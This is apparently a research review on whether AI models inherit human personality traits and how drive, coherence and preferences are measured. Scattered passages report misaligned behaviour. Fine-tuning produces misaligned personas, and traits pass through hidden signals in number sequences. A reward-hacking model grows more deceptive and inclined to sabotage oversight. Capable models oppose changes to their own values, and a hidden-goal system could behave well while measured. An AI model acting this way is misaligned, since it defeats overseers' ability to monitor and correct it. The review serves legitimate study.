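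The slope was .63 when they trained only the first three layers of the network and .37 when they trained only the last three. If both lines passed through 50% on both topics, raising unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% would raise unsafe do-it-yourself advice to 74% in the first case and 64% in the second. Developers can therefore loosen the connection between two behaviours by choosing which layers to train, a choice with no obvious counterpart in human upbringing.

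Unsafe advice about medicine and unsafe advice about shelves are arguably the same trait. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested two traits that are easier to tell apart, how harmful a model is and how it describes itself. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, on six harmful datasets. After training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, the model was harmful and said in 96 to 100% of trials that it resembled a misaligned AI rather than an aligned one. After training on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice, it was also harmful but chose the aligned description every time. The persona account can accommodate this result, because a villain who sincerely thinks he is a hero is a familiar character too. But it did not predict the result, and an account that can accommodate either result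 is less useful for forecasting.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning erodes a model's ability to tell characters apart. When such models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when they answered the same question again in the same role. If this explanation is right, the model has partly lost this ability, whether or not it has also switched from one character to another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to anthropomorphic explanations in general and favors one based on how similar the training data look to the original model.

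The evidence that these traits come from human writing is also incomplete. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, even when the pages were lightly edited into questions and answers. But models did give misaligned answers, up to 10% of the time, after fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from the same material. One interpretation they offer is that models had already learned the villain character in pretraining, and fine-tuning only linked it to the Assistant's role. Testing this would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which they could not afford.

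Traits can also pass between models without any description of a character. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training a second model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A model whose traits resemble those of another mind therefore did not necessarily get them from human text.

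### What questionnaires show

A more direct test is to compare the correlations among personality traits in models with those in people. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) did this for 18 early language models by examining how they associate personality words. The correlations mostly had the same direction as in human ratings but were much larger. But the pattern was not always stable across languages. In *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024), GPT-3's strongest correlation was between extraversion and agreeableness in Chinese (.71) and between conscientiousness and agreeableness in English (.47).

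Newer models also exaggerate the correlations in human answers. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 816 Chinese volunteers' answers to a 20-item personality test and asked them to predict how each person had answered nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. The correlations in the predictions closely matched the real ones in pattern but were larger, by a factor of about 1.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

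Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to noise in people's answers, which weakens the human correlations. But when they kept only the more attentive volunteers, the human correlations rose by only about 8%. On a reliability scale where 1 means no noise, the human answers averaged .75 and the model's .87. If the underlying correlations were equal, this difference would make the model's look .87/.75 = 1.16 times as large as the human ones, and even noise-free predictions would make them look only 1.33 times as large. So noise is probably not the full explanation, unless people's answers contain a lot of noise that this measure misses. The models also predicted all nine questionnaires from the same 20 answers, so their predictions left out whatever was peculiar to a person's stress or resilience. Leaving that out makes the questionnaires look more alike.

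Exaggeration of this size would not matter much for intelligence and drive, because it would turn the correlation of .04 between ability and persistence in people into one of about .06. A model's portrayal of clever characters would differ much from the truth only if the model had learned a link that is largely absent in people.

These studies concern how models represent other people, but Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, asked models about themselves. They gave six pretrained models, and versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, a personality test and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and goal-directed behaviour. The later training made the answers more stable and the correlations between traits more like those in people. For instance, self-regulation had no reliable relation to neuroticism, the tendency to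 worry, in the pretrained models, but in the trained models it was clearly lower when neuroticism was higher, as it is in people.

The models' answers about their own traits were a poor guide to their behavior. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be self-regulated raised its self-regulation score but did not reliably change how many risks it took.

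The largest models did somewhat better. Their associations ran in the same direction as in humans in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, though only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance. Han and colleagues did not test models that reason before they answer, so self-reports may have become more informative since. But their results are a good reason not to measure a model's drive with a questionnaire, because a model may call itself persistent only because it learned from text that disciplined people do, and still give up on the second attempt.

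### What text adds to the truth

For a human correlation to reach AI through text, people must write about each other in a way that reflects it, and the model must then behave as the text suggests. The first condition could easily fail, because people don't write about a random sample of humanity. Biographers, for example, prefer subjects who achieved something, and those subjects often had both talent and determination. Novelists give their characters whatever traits the plot needs, and a plot about a criminal mastermind usually needs a character who is driven as well as clever.

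The closest evidence on intelligence and drive comes from Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They used 77 million ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly–brave", and calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated across characters. They also had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, write responses typical of each end of a scale. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two ends gave each scale a direction inside the model, which let them calculate how similar any two directions were.

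Across 385 scales, the similarities inside the model correlated at .77 with those in the human ratings. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation among the directions, and Geng and colleagues identify them as intellectual competence and social warmth. In the 1960s, psychologists had found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of each other. The competence dimension includes "diligent–lazy" as well as the more expected "knowledgeable–ignorant" and "vague–precise".

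So the model's representations of knowledge and diligence partly overlap. In people, conscientiousness, which includes diligence, has almost no correlation with general mental ability (.01). Some of this difference may be justified, because knowledge is not the same as intelligence, and industrious people do seem to learn more. But the rest seems to come mainly from how people see each other. Geng and colleagues note that the ratings measure impressions, not what the characters are "really" like. They studied only one model, and did not test whether these directions affect its behavior.

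Diligence is a form of drive. Ambition is closer to power-seeking, but nobody seems to have published the corresponding correlation between how intelligent and how ambitious characters appear, although somebody could calculate it from the public ratings. Familiar stereotypes point in both directions. The scheming genius wants to rule the world, while the absent-minded professor has no interest in power. If the two were equally common, the overall correlation could be zero, but a model would not necessarily behave like the average of them. It might act like the schemer when told to win at any cost and like the professor when asked about beetles.

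The Assistant is also an AI, so the most relevant characters may not be human. Anthropic worries that fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator are bad role models, and suggests that developers add better ones to the training data. Language models learn from stories about machines with a will to survive, even though these stories may well reveal more about the people who wrote them than about machines. If very intelligent machines in fiction usually seek control, a model could learn to associate intelligence with seeking control, even if clever humans in fiction were harmless.

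Whether a more capable model would play a more intelligent character is a separate question. Training that rewards brilliant answers might make the Assistant more like a genius, and so give it the other traits that text associates with geniuses. But a model can be more capable than the character it plays. In *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), larger models' scores on mathematics problems generally varied less with the persona they had to adopt. In such models, the character's intelligence is weak evidence of the system's ability, and a correlation learned from text applies only to the character.

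### How long the inheritance lasts

Developers now follow pretraining with more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, whether or not it resembles anything people do in the training text. Marks and colleagues leave open how far models will stay persona-like as this continues. A commenter on *the persona selection model* called the question especially important and pointed to a scenario in which reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that a little reinforcement learning may mostly select among existing characters, by rewarding careful or helpful ones, while a lot of it "completely breaks" the persona account. The argument is plausible, but it comes without an experiment or an estimate of where the transition lies.

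The experiments so far use fairly light reinforcement learning, and they suggest that characters learned from human text survive it. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers about health, law, cars or code. The model became misaligned in many of these cases, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. In its reasoning, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training, it sometimes mentioned other characters instead, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues infer that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

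Traits learned from text influence the early stages of reinforcement learning, because the policy gradient can strengthen only actions that the model has tried, and at the start it tries what its character would do. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made versions of o3-mini without safety training more misaligned than the ordinary versions. They had not seen this difference when they trained GPT-4o to imitate written answers. But each update changes what the model tries next, so the original character's influence could fade over a long training run.

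Other results suggest that the character is easy to replace. After making GPT-4o misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment their test could detect. They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. These changes could be traits of a narrower character or just habits that help a model cheat successfully.

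Models may also keep some of the traits they learn from human text longer than others. Reinforcement learning on long programming tasks directly affects whether a model tries again after a failure, but hardly affects its sense of humour. Human writing could therefore remain a good guide to a model's humour long after it had stopped being useful for predicting how persistent the model is.

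## Measurements of capability and goal pursuit in AI models

Researchers can measure how hard language models pursue a goal, instead of inferring it from people, animals or training methods. The main difficulty is telling drive from capability. A model that does badly at a task may be unable to do better, or it may be able to but not try.

### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first tested what a model could do in small, separate steps, then checked how much of that ability it used in a larger task. They call this share the model's goal-directedness:

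goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it did no better than acting at random.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks' heights lie between 5 and 10 centimetres. The model isn't told them, but it can measure each block as often as it likes. The measurements are typically off by about 10%, so taking several helps. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size in the full task and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

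Suppose there are four blocks. Two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Say a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 centimetres, but its actual towers average only 16.2. Its score is

(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = .67

A model that is worse at measuring might be able to build towers of only 16 centimetres and actually average 15.9, for a score of .9. It builds shorter towers but uses more of its ability.

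The other tasks were harder. In one, the model had to decide how to split blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupted it. In the last, it had to do all of this and measure the blocks as well. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks, and ran each setting 30 times.

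Most of the models did not use their full ability, even on these simple tasks. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers.

The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Two further tests mostly agreed with this order. In the first, a tower collapsed while the model was building it, and the model could start again or give up. In the second, the researchers counted how many measurements a model took before settling on an estimate. The second test has a flaw, because some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, which can look like persistence.

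Goal-directedness was not strongly related to capability across the eight models tested. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. This suggests that more capable models need not be more driven, though eight models are too few to establish this.

The method assumes that a model tries its best on the small steps. If a model measures carelessly even when measuring is its only job, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. The models are also obsolete. Everitt and colleagues ran them in the spring of 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. Developers have since trained models much more on long tasks, where persistence helps, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest,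 though the method is still useful.

### Which goal is the model pursuing?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study, examined a single model in more detail. It had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through simple mazes that it could see in full. The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

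In mazes with a locked door, the model always fetched the key and got through. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time.

The model may have fetched keys in these runs only out of habit, since keys are usually useful in games and stories, so the runs alone don't establish that it wanted them. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity and reconstructed from it a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the exit. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This kind of evidence could help to distinguish a model that doesn't represent the exit's location from one that does but still doesn't go there.

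In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anybody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer describes the goal. A mouse running towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. In a maze without cheese, no route is better than another for finding it, so some definitions can't distinguish a wandering mouse from one looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid some of these problems, because it takes into account what an agent can achieve.

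The measure still depends on how the goal is described. A model that measures each block once may be trying half-heartedly to build the tallest possible tower, or trying hard to build a fairly tall one without wasting the user's time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A score of .67 is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The problem matters less when comparing two models on the same task, unless their developers trained them to value brevity differently.

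For the same reason, goal-directedness is not quite the same as drive. It covers only the goal that a user gives the model. A model that abandoned its towers to work persistently on something else would be very driven but would get a low score.

### A survey about hot messes

Other researchers have studied coherence instead of effort. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein noted that common stories about dangerous AI assume a very intelligent machine would also be very coherent. He doubted this because humans are the most intelligent animals but are also, in his words, "hot messes" who keep changing their minds and sabotaging their own plans.

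To test this, he asked acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to list AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations, 60 in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell any of them what he expected to find.

The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. This held separately for living creatures, organisations and AI models, but coherence at a given level of intelligence differed between the three categories. At the same level of intelligence, the judges considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures.

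Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since greater intelligence can spread in a species only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. If he is right, animals are a poor guide to how coherent an AI model will be, even if coherence falls with intelligence in both. The table of invented species illustrated the same problem.

The survey was small and informal, and Sohl-Dickstein himself called it a pilot study. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may not have been ranking the same thing. He had explained coherence to them with three questions: whether the entity seems to be maximising one fixed quantity, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post from 2026, points out that an entity can do well on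 one of these questions and badly on another. A thermostat does better than Google on the first question because it has only one goal. Somebody with many unrelated hobbies does badly on that question but may still avoid undermining themselves, unlike somebody who keeps making and breaking the same resolution.

Clever behaviour is also harder to understand. As Sohl-Dickstein noted, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can't tell what it is trying to do.

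A less coherent system wouldn't necessarily be less effective, either. Sohl-Dickstein proposed thinking of effectiveness as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that serves a consistent goal. If capability doubles while that fraction falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness still rises by half.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced the judges' opinions with a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

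error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

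They were interested in this share because a model with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, while a muddled model's failures should vary. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since superseded. The models answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they feel about being disconnected. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers per question.

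The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. When Hägele and colleagues divided answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer ones were also more inconsistent, although about equally accurate. So the pattern doesn't seem to arise only because models take longer and make more random mistakes on hard questions.

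This correlation doesn't show that long reasoning makes models inconsistent, because a model may reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4, which is, if anything, the opposite of what the correlation would suggest.

Results by model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors. Variance made up a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions, but its share stayed the same or grew on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both shrank as the networks grew, but bias shrank faster. They infer that larger networks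 learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably over many steps.

### What a share of error leaves out

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with the pursuit of goals. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, while a large model has 5 of each. Variance makes up 20% of the small model's error and 50% of the large model's, so the large model counts as more incoherent even though its bias and variance are both lower. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent by this measure. A commenter adds that good players of some games have to vary their moves at random to be unpredictable, and that this would also count as variance.

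The post also disputes what the small networks show, arguing that the smallest ones had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path to the bottom of the valley, not because they were heading for a different one.

One of the paper's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that they had studied only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues now call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They also say that the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent.

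A defender of the paper offered a better argument, that an AI system which was very good at achieving things in general but had learned the wrong goal should fail consistently, like the CoinRun agent that always ran to the end of the level. So inconsistent failures are some evidence that a system is not like that. The critic replied that a system hiding its real goal would behave well during the measurements, and its remaining errors could look random. Even the defender thought the evidence about much more capable systems was extremely weak.

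Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave over time involve steadily pursuing one fixed goal. But, as the critical post points out, only a tiny fraction involve producing grammatical English, and language models do that very well. As with Thorstad's old lady, counting possibilities shows little about a process that doesn't choose among them at random.

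The study has even less to do with drive. A student who works all night on a hard problem and gets a different wrong answer each time has a lot of drive, even though all of the student's error might be variance. Models that reason for longer may be trying harder.

### Preferences that become more consistent

A third group of studies asks models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these and made them choose one of each pair, in both orders. They then looked for a set of numbers, one utility for each outcome, that would explain the choices:

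*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ is how much that utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and σ is 1 for both, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

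Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge made choices that were better explained by assigning each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

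*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same trend with new outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues take it as a sign that models are developing values of their own, and their results on power are relevant to LeCun and Zador's argument. Models moderately preferred outcomes that would give them power without coercion, and this preference did not change with capability. More capable models tended to have a stronger dislike of outcomes that would give them power by force, but they were also more opposed to changes in their own values.

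These are statements about preferences, and they depend heavily on wording. A reader who reran part of the study found that GPT-4o-mini often chose receiving $30 over a stranger being saved from a fatal illness. The model's explanation suggested that it was comparing two pieces of news and not taking into account that the stranger would otherwise die. When the reader stated this explicitly, the model chose to save the stranger more than 99.9% of the time. The study's first author replied that GPT-4o-mini always saved the stranger when he tried the original wording, and that sums of money hardly affected the published results on fatal illness.

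Later tests found that models' preferences were only partly consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were mostly consistent about economic content, but that their choices also depended on irrelevant features, such as an option's position in the list. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each a step up from the one before. A model's preferences usually rose along the ladder, but with dips that contradicted its own direct comparisons between the steps.

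*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave eight models six kinds of dilemma and gradually raised the stakes. The stakes had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and dilemma, far more than the two or three expected by chance. The other 25 combinations showed no clear effect.

### Preferring without trying

People and animals usually work harder for things they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models do too.

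The researchers first needed tasks on which a model's effort could vary. Standard tests of science, mathematics and programming were unsuitable, because even the strongest encouragement did not raise the models' scores. This fits the idea that drive makes little difference on short questions with definite answers. Encouragement did improve some kinds of writing, so the researchers used persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.

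They then asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and again found consistent preferences. Next, they told each model that a particular outcome would happen if its text won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome in either its top third or its bottom third. Three other models judged the texts.

*Do LLMs Have Desires* tested seven models on four tasks and found that none wrote reliably better on any task for the outcomes it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing, though telling the models to try harder did. The models also wrote worse when success would lead to something harmful, such as research on biological weapons, so they had evidently taken in what was at stake.

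One reader suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful outcomes had appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change behaviour, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion. That is a reasonable answer, though models may have learned to avoid anything involving weapons whether or not they believe the scenario.

The models resemble the patients with auto-activation deficit, who responded better to instructions than to money. The causes are presumably very different, since the patients had lost a link between reward and effort that the models may never have had. But both cases show that a mind can rank outcomes sensibly without working harder for the ones it ranks higher.

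The results on effort, error and preference can therefore all be true. An archer might practise all day (strong drive), miss on all sides of the bull's-eye (high variance) and always say that archery is better than fishing (consistent preferences). Another archer might rank sports just as consistently but never practise. If more capable models are similarly consistent in how they rank outcomes, we still don't know whether they have strong drive like the first archer or lack it like the second.

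Only the studies of effort measure drive in the sense used here. Hägele and colleagues measured one aspect of coherence, and Mazeika and colleagues measured another, along with a stated liking for power. The lists of preferences, like the personality questionnaires, record models' statements, which may have little to do with their behavior.

### Eight models are very few

The finding of Everitt and colleagues that goal-directedness has no strong relation to capability rests on eight models. Even if two traits are completely unrelated, a small sample will usually show some correlation by chance. Researchers normally call a correlation statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. The smallest correlation that meets this standard is

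*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

where *n* is the number of models and *t* is a value from a standard table, which is 2.447 for eight models. This gives

*r* = 2.447 / √(5.99 + 6) ≈ .71

Even a large correlation, such as .3, has only about a one in ten chance of producing a significant result among eight models. Researchers would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the eight models showed a correlation of zero, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -.7 to .7. That result would therefore be much weaker evidence against a link than the near-zero correlations in people, which come from tens or hundreds of thousands of participants. With the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues used, a correlation would have to be about .41 or more to be significant.

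These figures also assume that the models are independent, which they are not. The eight models came from three companies, and models from the same company often share training data, methods and staff. If each company counted as one case, a correlation would have to exceed .997 to be significant. Models from the same company do differ, so the appropriate threshold is somewhere between that and the one for eight independent models.

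Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors also become more alike as models improve. If several models learned a habit from the same web pages, they are not independent evidence that intelligence produces it. Clever animals present a similar problem, because they all inherited their drives from the same early ancestors.

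Newer models are usually more capable and have had more practice at long tasks, so a correlation between capability and goal pursuit across model generations could be due to either factor or both.

Finally, the public can test only the models that companies release, and this selection can distort correlations, as it does in animals bred for performance. Companies also hold back models that pursue goals too aggressively. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would be missing from any comparison of released models, although such a comparison should include models like it.

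### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by experimenting on one model instead of comparing many. They could train several copies of a pretrained model on the same long tasks but reward them differently for stopping. Half the copies might get nothing for honestly reporting that they cannot finish, and the other half might get 0.3, as in the earlier example. They would then measure each copy's ability on small steps and its use of that ability in larger tasks, as Everitt and colleagues did. If the two groups were equally able but one was more goal-directed, the difference in reward would have changed drive without changing capability.

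Keeping capability equal would take some care, because a copy that gives up less often spends more time on hard problems and may learn more from them. The researchers might therefore have to compare copies at the same level of ability, even if some needed more training to reach it.

The reverse experiment would test more directly whether intelligence itself produces drive. Researchers could train some copies on short questions that require skill but no persistence, then test them on long tasks. If those copies also made fuller use of their abilities, greater capability would have increased drive by itself, since evolutionary history, differences between companies and rewards for persistence could not explain the result.

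A third possibility is to measure both traits in one model at regular intervals during its training. This could show whether goal-directedness rises during pretraining or during reinforcement learning on long tasks. The earliest versions would be hard to test, because a model fresh from pretraining continues a text and doesn't reliably carry out a task.

Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one condition and told it that its answer didn't matter in another. The model did better with the first prompt and worse with the second, but even with encouragement it did not come close to using its full ability. Its parameters were the same throughout, so effort can change while capability does not. However, an instruction lasts for only one conversation, and training could have a different effect. Everitt and colleagues suggest training models for goal-directedness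 as a next step.

The small networks of Hägele and colleagues come closer to the reverse experiment, since they differed in size but learned the same task from the same kind of data. Comparing them shows how errors change with capability when the goal stays fixed, but it can't show whether drive changes, because a network that only imitates the next step of a program has no opportunity to give up.

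In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, researchers trained one open model to have a particular attitude to risk, then recovered that attitude from its choices between options it had not seen in training. This worked for two different attitudes. Developers can apparently set at least some preferences directly, so a preference that appears in most capable models need not be a consequence of capability.

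*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies the preference measurements to checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in its training. It uses 500 concepts and 12,500 comparisons per model, and scores each model from 0 (complete indifference) to 1 (perfectly stable preferences). Its margins of error do not include variation between training runs. In any study of this kind, a change between two checkpoints may be peculiar to one run, so researchers who want to know whether drive generally grows with capability will have to train the same model several times. This is expensive for large models but feasible for small ones.
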